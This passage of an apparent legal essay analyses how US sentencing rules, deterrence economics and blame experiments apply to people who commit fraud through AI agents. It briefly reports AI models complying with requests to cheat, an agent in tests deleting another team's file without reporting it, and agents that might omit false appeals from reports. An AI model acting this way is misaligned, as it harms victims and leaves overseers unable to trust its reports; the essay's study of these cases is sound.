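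The federal loss table gives this incentive only in steps. Under the amended table, losses of $351,000 and $750,000 both add 12 levels, so a delegator whose agents have taken $351,000 can let them take nearly $400,000 more before the table adds anything. The next step adds two more levels and covers losses up to $2 million. Few swindlers know the table well enough to plan around it. A judge can also account for where a loss falls within a step by sentencing at the top or bottom of the range.

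Marginal deterrence is a poor argument for adding a fixed increase to a sentence because the offender used AI. Suppose the law added two levels whenever someone committed fraud through an AI agent. The delegator would incur the whole increase with the first false appeal, so the increase would give them no additional reason to stop at 200 appeals instead of 40,000. It might discourage people from using agents for fraud at all, but once they have started, only a penalty that grows with the harm gives them a reason to limit the harm.

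### Three ways to commit the same fraud

The federal guidelines show how far existing rules already punish scale. Suppose the delegator in version A could have committed the fraud in any of three ways:

- **By hand.** The offender writes 200 appeals. At the same rate of success as the agents, 15 people give $200 each, a total of $3,000.
- **With five human helpers.** The offender leads five people who know that the charity does not exist. Together they send 40,000 appeals and take $600,000 from 3,000 people.
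- **With AI agents.** The agents send the same 40,000 appeals and take the same $600,000 from the same 3,000 people.

In each case, the offence is wire fraud, the offender is in criminal history category I, and no donor suffers substantial financial hardship. The calculation uses the guidelines in force since 1 November 2026, the effective date of the latest amendments (U.S. Sentencing Commission, *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts*, 2026). It omits the reduction for pleading guilty, which is available in all three cases.

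| | By hand | Five human helpers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level for wire fraud | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Money lost | 0 | +12 | +12 |
| Ten or more victims | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| False claim to act for a charity | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Organising five or more participants | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| **Offence level** | **11** | **27** | **23** |
| **Range in months** | **8–14** | **70–87** | **46–57** |

The charity increase applies even though this charity was invented. The guideline's commentary gives the example of someone who collects money for a famine relief organisation that doesn't exist.

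Moving from handwritten appeals to AI agents adds 12 levels, all because of the larger loss, and raises the minimum recommended prison term from 8 months to 46. The law therefore already punishes the delegator far more for the larger fraud, without any reference to AI. The minimum term rises only about sixfold when the loss rises 200-fold, but the same is true when a person steals $600,000 without AI.

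The increase for victims measures scale less well. It adds two levels for ten or more victims, so the offender with 15 victims gets the same increase as the one with 3,000. Until 2015, the guidelines added four levels for 50 victims and six for 250. The Commission then replaced those steps with increases of four levels if at least five victims suffer substantial financial hardship and six if at least 25 do.

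A larger number of victims can still raise the sentence if enough of them suffer financial hardship. If 25 of the 3,000 donors (less than 1%) gave money they needed for rent or medicine, the delegator with AI agents would get six levels for victims instead of two. That would bring the offence level to 27, the same as for the offender with human helpers in the table. Someone who lets agents approach thousands of strangers has little idea how many of them can afford to give.

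The 2026 change to the loss table, which took two levels off both large frauds, will shorten many other sentences, whatever tools the offenders used. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Data Briefing Video Transcript* (2026) estimated that the proposed inflation adjustment would have taken two levels off for 37% of the people sentenced under the theft and fraud guideline in fiscal year 2024. The law firm Steptoe describes the final package as incremental and says it left several more ambitious proposals for later.

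### The missing organiser increase

The offender with human helpers and the delegator with AI agents do the same harm to the same number of donors, but section 3B1.1 of the guidelines raises the start of the sentencing range by two years for the offender with human helpers. The section adds four levels for someone who organises or leads criminal activity that involves five or more participants or is "otherwise extensive", three for a manager or supervisor of such activity, and two for someone who directs a smaller operation.

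A participant must be a person who is criminally responsible for the offence, but need not have been convicted. The commentary excludes an undercover police officer, for example. An AI agent doesn't count either, since it is not a person and no court can hold it responsible. The delegator could therefore direct thousands of agents without receiving the increase.

The difference can be even larger for a first offender. People with no criminal history points can normally have two levels taken off, but only if they receive no increase under section 3B1.1. This reduction would take the delegator with AI agents down to level 21, or 37 to 46 months. The offender with human helpers would stay at level 27, where the range starts 33 months higher.

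The same gap exists when human helpers are blameless, so the guidelines do not specifically reward people for replacing criminals with software. If the five helpers had believed the charity was real, they would not be participants, and their leader would also be at level 23. The commentary allows a judge to count unwitting outsiders when deciding whether an operation is extensive, but the defendant must still have led at least one criminally responsible person.

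A mixed group is harder to classify. Suppose the delegator directed fifty AI agents and one human partner who knew about the fraud. The delegator would get at least two levels for directing the partner. Whether they got four could depend on the court, because some courts judge whether an operation is extensive mainly by the number of people involved, and others look more generally at its size and complexity. In the second kind of court, the agents' work might help to justify the full increase, but only because the delegator also led a human partner.

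Whether the law should close the gap depends partly on why leaders receive longer sentences. According to the guidelines' commentary, the main reason is relative responsibility: the leader of a group is usually more to blame than its other members. This reason makes little sense when there are no other members. A delegator who uses AI agents is already responsible for the whole fraud, and the judge has nobody less responsible to compare them with.

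The commentary adds that leaders tend to profit more and may be more dangerous or more likely to reoffend. These reasons apply at least as well to someone who delegates to AI agents. The delegator doesn't have to share the $600,000, and can start a new campaign without finding five more people willing to break the law.

However, the offender with five helpers drew them into a serious crime for which all five could go to prison. The delegator who used AI agents committed no such wrong, so some of the four-level difference is justified, though the guidelines offer no way to divide it between the harm to the helpers and the danger of running a large operation.

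### Increases that might fill the gap

A prosecutor could seek another increase to make up the difference. The most obvious is the one for sophisticated means, which adds two levels for especially complex or intricate conduct in carrying out or hiding a fraud. The Commission considered changing that definition when it proposed revisions to the fraud guideline in the Federal Register (2025). With this increase, the delegator would reach level 25, with a range of 57 to 71 months. The minimum would still be 13 months lower than for the offender with human helpers.

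Using an AI agent isn't necessarily sophisticated. Typing "raise money for this charity" is very simple, and 40,000 similar emails may amount to a simple fraud repeated many times. The increase would fit better if the agents invented a different identity for each donor and moved the money through a chain of accounts. But the guideline requires the defendant to have intentionally engaged in or caused the sophisticated conduct. If the agents devised the chain of accounts without the delegator's knowledge, the delegator could deny having intentionally caused it.

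This increase also doesn't change the sentencing gap between someone who leads human helpers and someone who uses agents. If a gang of humans used the same chain of accounts, its leader would receive the two levels for sophisticated means as well as the four for leadership.

Section 3B1.3 adds two levels for using a special skill to make an offence much easier to commit or conceal. It defines a special skill as one that members of the public don't have and that usually requires substantial education, training or a licence. Its examples include pilots, lawyers and chemists. The sentencing report on Robert Morris, who wrote the 1988 worm, included an increase of this kind.

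AI agents tend to make the increase for special skill less relevant, because delegators need to know less as agents become more capable. Anthropic is concerned that less experienced attackers could now do work that used to require teams of skilled hackers. A delegator who can't code has not used a special skill, however skilfully the agent performs. An engineer who builds the agents from scratch might have, but the increase would then apply to the engineer and not to someone who bought that expertise as a service. A judge also can't add this increase to one for leading other offenders.

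The increase for using a minor is a more interesting comparison. Section 3B1.4 adds two offence levels if the defendant used, or tried to use, someone under 18 to commit the offence or avoid getting caught. It doesn't require the defendant to have led a group, or the child to be criminally responsible. This shows that the Commission can increase the offence level for acting through a person whom the law may not hold fully responsible.

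But the reason for the rule does not apply to software. An adult who recruits a child for a crime exposes the child to danger and may damage the rest of their life. The drug guideline has a similar provision for certain leaders who knowingly involve someone who is under 18, at least 65, pregnant or otherwise unusually vulnerable. All these people need protection from the offender. There is no comparable reason to protect AI agents unless they turn out to have interests that a criminal could harm.

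### Counting the same harm twice

If no existing sentence increase quite fits, a legislature or sentencing commission could create one for using AI agents. Doing so would risk double counting, which means raising the sentence twice for the same feature of an offence.

Under the guidelines, increases generally add up, even when they overlap, unless an instruction says otherwise. The commentary on drug offences, for instance, lets a judge add one increase for releasing hazardous waste and another for growing marijuana on public land, even if the offender did both on the same plot. But under the same commentary, a drug offender who gets an increase for supplying an unusually vulnerable person doesn't also get the general vulnerable-victim increase because of that person. Federal courts usually object to double counting only when one increase punishes a harm that another rule has already fully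 taken into account.

Suppose a new rule added two levels for using an AI agent in a fraud. The delegator in version A would move from level 23 to level 25, and the bottom of the sentencing range would rise from 46 to 57 months. The reason for those 11 months determines whether they are double counting. If the reason is that the agents took $600,000, the delegator has already received 12 levels for that loss. If a human gang took the same money from the same donors by telephone, nobody would suggest adding two levels for using telephones.

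Raising the sentence because of the number of people deceived would overlap less with the present rules, which treat 15 victims and 3,000 the same unless some of them suffer hardship. But a legislature worried about this should restore the extra sentence increases at 50 and 250 victims. Those would apply to both the delegator with AI agents and the leader of the human gang, but not to someone who used an agent to write a single dishonest letter.

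An increase for serious danger that never turned into harm would better avoid the problem. For example, the loss table measures only money, so it does not capture the danger from the agents that could have shut down hospital equipment. A new rule could also target the ability to run a large criminal operation alone, which section 3B1.1 does not cover. That rule should add fewer than four levels, because the delegator has not drawn anyone else into crime. It should not apply on top of section 3B1.1 when the delegator's human partners have already triggered the full increase.

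Raising the sentence for danger would rarely be appropriate in version B, because the conviction is already based on the danger the delegator ignored. The judge can still consider how many donors lost money and how much they lost.

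## Deciding whether difficulty of detection should raise the sentence

A prosecutor could also argue that the delegator in version A deserves a longer sentence because the agents made the fraud harder to discover. According to White & Case's *DOJ Recommends AI-Specific Sentencing Enhancement*, the US Justice Department's Criminal Division asked the Sentencing Commission to consider increasing sentences for crimes involving AI, partly because AI can "enable offenders to delay or avoid detection". The Philippine Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning when it upheld higher penalties for crimes committed with computers.

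The argument for raising sentences when crimes are hard to detect can be about deterrence or blame. The deterrence argument applies to anyone the police are unlikely to catch, whatever the reason, but the blame argument applies only to people who deliberately hid what they were doing.

### Harm divided by the chance of punishment

The deterrence argument comes from economics. It assumes that people commit a crime when they expect to gain more than they lose, and that the expected loss depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of receiving it. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, trace the resulting formula to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. If a crime does harm h and the chance of punishment is p, the right fine is h/p. The expected fine is then p × h/p = h, which equals the harm the crime does.

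For a crime that does $1,000 of harm, the fine should be $2,000 if half of offenders pay it, and $10,000 if only one in ten does. Similar reasoning applies to prison. Suppose people who commit a certain fraud have a 20% chance of serving six months, so the expected term is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months. If AI agents cut that chance to 5%, the sentence would have to rise to 24 months to keep the expected term the same, since 0.05 × 24 is also 1.2.

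Polinsky and Shavell credit the economist Gary Becker with the further point that if the government can choose how much to spend on catching people, it can raise the fine and save money on investigators. A $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection and a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance both have an expected value of $1,000, but the second policy is cheaper. This reasoning could tempt a legislature to set longer sentences for AI crime instead of paying for investigations.

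The delegator in version A faces 46 to 57 months under the federal guidelines. If that range is right for a 20% chance of punishment, the bottom would have to rise to 184 months, or more than 15 years, to compensate for a fall to 5%. For a fall to 2%, it would have to rise to 38 years, well above the 20-year maximum for a single count of wire fraud. Adding two offence levels, as the guidelines do for sophisticated means, raises the bottom only from 46 to 57 months, which makes up for a fall from 20% to about 16%. So if agents make detection much harder, the usual increase would barely affect the expected penalty, and a sentence that fully compensated would be longer than most people would accept for this fraud.

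The economists Polinsky and Shavell say there is no simple formula for the best prison term, because imprisonment burdens society as well as the prisoner. They would fine offenders up to everything they own before using prison. But for a $600,000 fraud with a 5% chance of punishment, dividing the harm by that chance gives a fine of $12 million, which few people could pay.

They also point out that the first years in prison may be the worst, because of stigma and brutality, and that people care less about years in the distant future. Suppose an offender would dislike the first six months as much as the next 18 combined. A 24-month term would then be only twice as bad as a six-month term, so a 5% chance of 24 months would deter half as much as a 20% chance of six months.

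### Are AI agents harder to trace?

The formula cannot be applied without an estimate of p. Nobody appears to have measured what share of crimes committed through AI agents end in punishment, or compared it with the share for similar crimes committed without them. This is difficult mainly because nobody can count the crimes that went unnoticed.

Some agents probably make an offender easier to catch. An agent that runs on a developer's service can leave an account name, a payment record, the delegator's instructions and a log of what it did, while a human gang that plans a fraud in person leaves none of these. Developers also look for misuse. Anthropic itself discovered the 2025 espionage campaign, and its records were detailed enough to compare how long the AI and a human operator spent on a stage of an attack.

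These advantages disappear when the delegator downloads an openly released model and runs it on their own computer. The developer can't see what the agents are doing, and the delegator can switch off or delete the logs. Even when a complete log exists, investigators have to know where to look for it. An email or a payment doesn't normally show which agent sent it, let alone who set the agent to work.

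Replacing people with agents also removes potential witnesses. Sanchirico's *Detection Avoidance* (2006) explains that destroying documents is less useful to an offender whose employees or conspirators may have secretly kept copies to bargain with. Each human helper therefore adds to the offender's risk. Someone who delegates only to AI agents has no accomplice who might make a deal with the prosecutor, though a developer that keeps logs may be a similar source of evidence.

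The effect on detection is less clear when agents carry out many small frauds instead of a few large ones. A person who loses $200 may not bother to complain, but a larger campaign has more victims who might. Suppose each victim independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting the fraud. The chance of at least one report is about 1.5% for an offender who deceives 15 people by hand, and about 95% for a delegator whose agents deceive 3,000. But the police may not pursue a single loss of $200, even if someone reports it. If the agents used a different charity name for every few donors, the police might also receive several complaints without realising they concerned the same fraud.

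Evidence about computer crime in general doesn't settle the question. Offenders were hard to identify before AI agents existed, and Do and Selvadurai (2025) discuss anonymity and the complexity of attribution as problems for cybercrime law as a whole. TechTarget reports that rented malware lets people with little technical skill carry out attacks that are difficult to attribute, and that when police break up a group, its members often start again elsewhere. It also cites a count of 138 ransomware groups that claimed victims in 2025, up from 98 in 2024. That count doesn't measure the share of offenders who go to prison, and it doesn't distinguish AI agents from ordinary software.

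The FBI's count of complaints that mention AI doesn't help much either. It misses victims who didn't notice the AI, but the police may still catch the offenders in those cases. A donor who thinks a person wrote a fundraising appeal can give the police the number of the account that received the money.

The most plausible guess is that agents on a closely monitored service are often easier to trace than a human gang, and that agents on the delegator's own computers are often harder to trace. In the earlier example with an expected term of 1.2 months, the formula gives a sentence of 4 months if the chance of punishment is 30% and 60 months if it is 2%. A single increase for everyone who used an AI agent would therefore be too high for some offenders and too low for others, even if deterrence were the only aim.

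Tax law has the same problem on a smaller scale. *Crime and Punishment in Taxation* observes that the chance of detection varies dramatically between items on a single tax return, but the penalties don't reflect this. It proposes an extra penalty equal to a fraction of the legitimate amount reported on the same line as the false one. At 5%, someone who hid a false deduction among $1 million of real ones would pay an extra $50,000, but someone who hid it among $20,000 would pay only $1,000. The penalty rises when the false item is harder to find, and nobody has to estimate the probability of detection. A charity that hid 200 dishonest appeals among 40,000 honest ones might be comparable, but there is no such simple measure of how well an agent hides the person behind it.

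### Higher penalties and better hiding

Offenders can change their chance of being punished, which has so far been treated as a fixed feature of the crime. Sanchirico argues that a higher penalty discourages some people from committing the crime but gives those who still commit it a stronger reason to cover it up.

*Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) shows that increasing punishment can lead to more crime when offenders can hide. An invented example shows how this could happen. A delegator can commit one fraud that brings in $60,000, or follow it with a second that brings in $18,000. The chance of punishment for each fraud is 20%. For $35,000, the delegator can set up a system of false names and accounts that cuts this chance to 5% and works for both frauds. The table gives the expected profit after fines and the cost of hiding.

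| Delegator's choice | Fine of $100,000 per fraud | Fine of $300,000 per fraud |
|---|---|---|
| One fraud, no hiding | **$40,000** | $0 |
| One fraud, with hiding | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Two frauds, no hiding | $38,000 | −$42,000 |
| Two frauds, with hiding | $33,000 | **$13,000** |

With the lower fine, the delegator does best by committing one fraud and not buying the hiding system. Tripling the fine makes the delegator worse off, but it also makes the system worth buying, and once the delegator has it, the second fraud becomes worthwhile too. The number of frauds doubles, while the expected number of punishments falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

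The result depends on the figures. A fine of $600,000 would make every choice in the table unprofitable, and the delegator would commit no fraud. Langlais (2008), in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, also finds that tougher policies can lead to fewer arrests, but still recommends the highest possible fine when offenders' efforts to hide respond more to the frequency of punishment than to its severity. So a longer sentence for AI crime wouldn't necessarily backfire. The risk that it will is greatest when hiding is cheap and reusable, as it may be for a delegator who can tell the agents to invent a new identity for every campaign.

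Legislators could respond by punishing the hiding as well. Sanchirico thinks this is less effective than it seems, because people can also hide the cover-up. Suppose a delegator deletes the agents' logs and then considers forging a record of a disk failure to explain the gap. In a numerical example from Sanchirico, an offender spends $1,000 on a second cover-up like this. It lowers the chance of a fine for the first cover-up by two percentage points, but adds a one-point chance of a fine for the second. If both fines are $400,000, the offender's expected fines fall by $4,000. If both are $1 million, they fall by $10,000, so higher fines make the second cover-up more attractive.

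In theory, the law could solve this by punishing each further layer of concealment more severely than the last, but no court could reliably tell the layers apart. Sanchirico would keep penalties for cover-ups but rely more on making cover-ups less effective. For AI agents, that could mean requiring the companies that host them to keep logs that users cannot alter or delete. A delegator would then gain little by spending more on concealment. Tabbach and Nussim, in *Controlling Avoidance*, similarly find that regulating avoidance in advance, where feasible, reduces the incentive to engage in it. Such regulation would not be very feasible for agents that run on the delegator's own computer, because there is no hosting company to keep the log.

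### Certainty and severity

The formula treats a 5% chance of 24 months as equivalent to a 20% chance of six, but research on actual offenders suggests that they are not. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment (Nagin, in *Deterrence*). Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reviews studies of how people see the risk and also finds that perceived certainty matters most.

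One of the studies Nagin finds most convincing is about a sentence increase much like the one Monaco wanted for AI. Under Project Exile, federal prosecutors in Richmond, Virginia, took over gun cases against people with felony records, who then faced much longer sentences than they would have under state law. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig compared homicide arrests of adults with those of juveniles in Richmond, and the city's gun homicide rate with rates in similar cities. They found no apparent deterrent effect.

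Harsher sentences can deter some crime. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared them with people who had been tried for a second such felony but convicted of a lesser offense. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the group facing the longer sentence. That is a modest reduction for such a large threat, and the cost of imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

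Nagin thinks adding time to a short sentence deters more than adding it to a long one. If so, moving from six months to 24 might have some effect, but moving from 46 months to 184 would have much less effect than the formula implies. Long sentences also deter little because offenders generally don't know the penalties for specific crimes, according to NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US Justice Department's research agency, so an AI enhancement can't deter a delegator who has never heard of it.

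Fraud may be different from the crimes in these studies. Nagin acknowledged to the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2000) that much of the evidence does not concern economic crime. Someone who plans a fraud for weeks may weigh the risks more carefully than someone who pulls a gun in an argument. But careful planners should also notice a change in the chance of detection, and an experiment on a hacker forum suggests that they do. Stibbe, Ruiter and colleagues (2025) posted fake advertisements for stolen account details and found that fewer people viewed the ones warning that the accounts were monitored. This evidence concerns people interested in online crime, but it is indirect because viewing a post is not a crime.

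Nagin notes, however, that the certainty of being caught deters people only if something unpleasant follows, though the punishment need not be draconian. In an experiment he describes, the threat of even a short time in jail made people much more likely to pay overdue fines. A government worried about untraceable agents would therefore probably deter more fraud by making them traceable than by adding years to the sentences of the few offenders it catches.

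### Whose fault is a low chance of capture?

Even if longer sentences did deter people, they might be unfair. Retributivists, who think punishment should match what the offender deserves, generally hold that a disproportionately large punishment is wrong even when it would do some good, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* explains. *Retributivism and Proportionality* describes another part of proportionality, the principle that equally serious crimes should receive equally severe punishments.

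Suppose two delegators commit identical frauds, one in a state with many fraud investigators and the other in a state with few. Under the formula, the second delegator should get a longer sentence, despite having done nothing worse and having no control over how many investigators the state employs. The extra time would be meant to deter other people and to make up for the government's failure to hire enough investigators.

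Many people seem to share this objection. In *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999) asked 699 people eligible for jury service to set punitive damages in cases where a company had injured someone and already owed $200,000 in compensation. In different versions, companies ended up paying in 1 in 100, 1 in 10 or 1 in 5 such situations. Under the formula, the company should pay $20 million in total at 1 in 100 and $1 million at 1 in 5. Participants' typical punitive awards were about $0.9 million and $1 million respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant.

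Schkade and colleagues also checked whether the participants had simply not thought about deterrence. They asked 84 law students at the University of Chicago, where required courses teach the theory, whether the tax authorities should impose higher penalties in a state with fewer tax agents. Three-quarters said no. Their reaction doesn't prove the policy is unjust, and some may have disliked the unequal treatment of two states more than the formula itself. But it suggests that a judge who openly lengthened a sentence because the police rarely catch such offenders would struggle to convince the public.

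The philosopher Alan Goldman called a closely related problem the paradox of punishment. As Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2024* (2024) presents it, the police catch so few criminals that a proportionate punishment is unlikely to deter, while one severe enough to deter is more than the offender deserves. The course notes suggest catching more criminals, so that milder punishments would deter. AI agents' logs, when they survive, offer another partial solution. If a delegator caught for one fraud has committed ten, the prosecutor may be able to use the logs to prove the other nine and ask for a sentence that reflects all of them. That is fairer than adding time for crimes the delegator might have committed.

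Defenders of a longer sentence can reply that many offenders make themselves hard to catch. A delegator who tells the agents to move the donations through twenty accounts makes it harder for donors to get their money back and gives the fraud more time to reach other people. These are further harms that the delegator chose. Schkade and colleagues suspect that stealth also makes people angrier, although their study didn't test this.

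This reply is convincing, but it supports a much narrower increase than the formula does. Nearly everyone who commits fraud hopes to get away with it, and the ordinary sentence already reflects that. A harsher sentence should require that the delegator took steps to prevent discovery beyond those needed to deceive the donors.

### Disguises

The law already distinguishes between criminals who are hard to recognise and those who disguise themselves. A burglar who works at night is hard to identify but is not disguised. If the burglar wears a mask, some legislatures treat that as an additional wrong, though their definitions of that wrong differ.

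In Florida, a crime generally moves up one degree if the offender wore a hood, mask or other device that concealed their identity while committing it. Moving from a third-degree to a second-degree felony raises the maximum prison sentence from five years to 15. In Canada, wearing a disguise with intent to commit an indictable offence (the more serious kind) is a separate crime with a maximum sentence of ten years. California makes it a misdemeanour to wear a mask or other disguise to escape recognition while committing an offence.

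California's rule is the best model for AI agents because it depends on why the person wore the disguise. Florida's wording does not expressly mention a purpose, so it could cover a shoplifter who wore a surgical mask to avoid catching flu. An increase for every crime committed through an AI agent would be too broad in the same way, since most people use agents to save time. The Criminal Division's proposal covers AI used to prepare or commit an offence as well as AI used to avoid arrest, but the argument from concealment supports an increase only for avoiding arrest.

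A purpose test would be easy to apply if the delegator in version A had told the agents to change the charity's name after every 20 donors so that nobody could connect the complaints. It would be harder to apply if the delegator had run an openly released model at home, because some people do so to save money or to keep private data from a company. The choice alone therefore proves little. A message saying that the usual service "keeps records" would be much better evidence, as would a habit of using the monitored service for everything except the fraud.

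Agents sometimes hide things without being told to, like the one in Gray Swan's tests that deleted another team's file and didn't report it. If fundraising agents left false appeals out of their reports, the fraud would be harder for investigators to detect, but the delegator might not know about it either. The delegator should not get a longer sentence for that concealment unless they asked for it, or found out and let it continue.

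If the court has already raised the delegator's offense level by two for sophisticated means because of the chain of twenty accounts, raising it again under a separate rule about detection would count the same chain twice.

In version B, the delegator recklessly ignored the warnings in the log but did not conceal the log from investigators. If the delegator had deleted it to stop anyone else from reading the warnings, there would be a good case for a longer sentence, even if a copy on the developer's servers meant that the deletion made no difference to the investigation.

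## Correcting for how people judge delegated harm

Judges have some discretion in sentencing, and how they use it depends partly on how badly they think the delegator behaved. Experiments suggest that people often judge a harm less harshly when someone causes it through a go-between, and that people are more willing to cheat when they can leave the cheating to a machine.

### Cheating by setting a goal

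*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence about people who delegate. In its first study, 597 people in the United States watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one to six cents per roll, depending on the number reported, not the number rolled. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and reporting a six every time earned 60 cents.

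Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed by writing rules, choosing examples for it to learn from, or turning a dial with seven settings between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| Method of reporting | What a participant had to do to cheat | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Report a false number | 95% |
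| Rules | Tell the program which false numbers to report | about 75% |
| Examples | Choose dishonest reports for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Goal | Turn the dial away from accuracy | about 15% |

In a second study with 801 people, those offered a program could instead report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, and their results were almost the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating feel less bad because people can profit from a lie without spelling it out. The 15% figure probably overstates this effect, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, and a person who turned it at random would have had a 14% chance of landing on that setting. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of counting honest people.

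Participants who wrote rules also cheated more than those who reported in person, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. The rule writers had to state the lie explicitly, so vagueness can't explain the difference. Handing over the act seems to make some people less honest even when they decide exactly what the machine will do.

### Helpers who refuse

People usually instruct AI agents in writing, not with a dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for an AI model and for a human helper. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked the AI to cheat more. In a fourth study, participants earned money and reported it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted the AI to declare 82.9% of their income, slightly less than the 85.0% they wanted a human helper to declare.

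Human and AI helpers differed much more. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, people complied only about 25–40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Four AI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) complied about 60% of the time in the tax game and 95% in the die-roll game. Adding an explicit ban on false reports to the end of the instructions reduced the models' compliance the most, but a dishonest delegator has no reason to add one. These models are now old, and current ones may refuse more or less often.

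An obedient helper makes fraud more likely to succeed, which is a good reason to worry about AI agents. It is a weaker reason to assign more blame to a particular delegator, because someone who asks for a lie is equally dishonest whether the helper obeys or refuses.

Delegating to machines doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made people behave better in a game where group members risk losing their money unless they contribute enough to a shared fund. In that game, a selfish agent could cost its owner money. The delegator in version A has no such reason to make the agents behave well, since only the donors lose.

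### Blaming the person in the middle

Other experiments study the people who judge delegators. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four to share 20 points, each worth about $2.40. One player, the dictator, could give everyone five points or choose an unfair split, with nine each for the dictator and a second player and one each for the other two. In the main version, the dictator could instead let the second player decide. One of the two players who stood to lose could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

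Dictators who personally chose the unfair split lost an average of 4.27 points as punishment. When a dictator let the second player decide and that player chose the unfair split, the dictator lost only 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. Dictators seem to have anticipated this, since 56% delegated when punishment was possible, compared with 17% when it was not.

In another version, the dictator could delegate only to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. Punishment fell from 4.64 points for choosing the unfair split directly to 2.98 for leaving it to the die, a 36% reduction, compared with 69% when the dictator delegated to a person. It seems to be harder to escape blame when nobody else can be blamed. An AI agent is like the die in this respect, although, unlike a die, it follows instructions.

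Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, found that people punished a player less for acting through an intermediary, even when the intermediary was completely passive. The player could either divide $10 with a poorer player or sell an intermediary the right to divide it. A fourth player could then reduce the first player's earnings. Across 64 people, the average punishment was $5.22 for keeping the whole $10 and $4.30 for selling the right for $10, although the poorer player got nothing in either case.

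However, punishment did not clearly fall in a variant where the money was taken from the poorer player instead of withheld from them. Fraud involves taking money, so the leniency in Coffman's main game may not fully apply to it.

### When the delegate is a machine

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether people judge delegation to a machine differently from delegation to a person. At a German university, 149 people solved logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's pay. Some had another participant as their delegate, and others had an equally accurate algorithm. The person affected could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

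After a wrong answer, people gave an average of €1.30 to someone who had delegated to the algorithm and €0.85 to someone who had relied on their own work. In the group that could delegate to a person instead, the averages were about the same, at €0.83 for those who delegated and €0.73 for those who relied on their own work. Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to machines makes it easier to avoid punishment.

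This is weak evidence about crime, because the delegators had done nothing dishonest and people rewarded them on average even when things went wrong. The gain from using the algorithm was statistically significant and the gain from using a person was not, but that doesn't show the two gains differ. Participants also didn't delegate significantly more often to the algorithm, so they don't seem to have used it to avoid blame.

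Feier's result also seems to conflict with Bartling and Fischbacher's, in which delegating to a person shifted more blame than delegating to a die. One likely reason is that their human delegates chose to be unfair, whereas Feier's only got puzzles wrong, which left little blame to shift.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a story much closer to Krook's example of an agent told to make lots of money. About 160 people in the UK and US read that an AI had hacked bank accounts, and rated the user's blame and the AI's blame on scales from 0 to 100.

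| What the user did | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Told the AI to make money | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither set the goal nor chose the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

In a further experiment, adding the developer to the story made people see the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause of the harm. A defence lawyer might therefore help the delegator by talking about the developer, even if the developer's role has no bearing on what the delegator knew.

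In these studies, people cheated most when they only had to set a goal, and observers blamed users much less for setting a goal than for ordering the crime. This is a problem for courts, because someone who wants a fraud but never asks for one may find it easier to start and be blamed less afterwards.

Carro and Lagnado's user had an innocent goal, so it was reasonable to blame that user less, whereas Köbis's participants could see that turning the dial towards profit meant giving up accuracy. In a real case, both kinds of delegator might write the same instruction, such as "raise as much as you can", so a court would need other evidence to tell them apart.

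*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held someone more responsible for a morally bad outcome when their teammate was an AI than when it was another person, and examined whether perceived autonomy explained the difference. Carro and Lagnado also think autonomy matters. If an AI seems to be carrying out orders, the blame stays with the human, but if it seems to have made its own decision, some of the blame moves to the AI. A defence lawyer would therefore want to describe the fundraising agents as independent, while a prosecutor would want to call them tools.

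### The moral crumple zone

The last row of Carro and Lagnado's table is puzzling because the user it describes neither set the goal nor chose the method, but received as much blame as the user who told the AI to make money. Perhaps people blame a user partly for being the nearest human.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of misplaced blame a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The backup driver in the Uber crash may be an example, though an imperfect one, since she could have watched the road.

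Suppose a charity's director sets the fundraising target and tells a junior employee to check the agents' 40,000 appeals. Reading each one for 30 seconds would take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. If the employee has two days, most of the appeals will go out unread. The employee may still look more culpable than the director, because the employee's name is on the approval form and the director never saw an appeal. A court that judges them by how close they were to the harm could then wrongly blame the employee and excuse the director.

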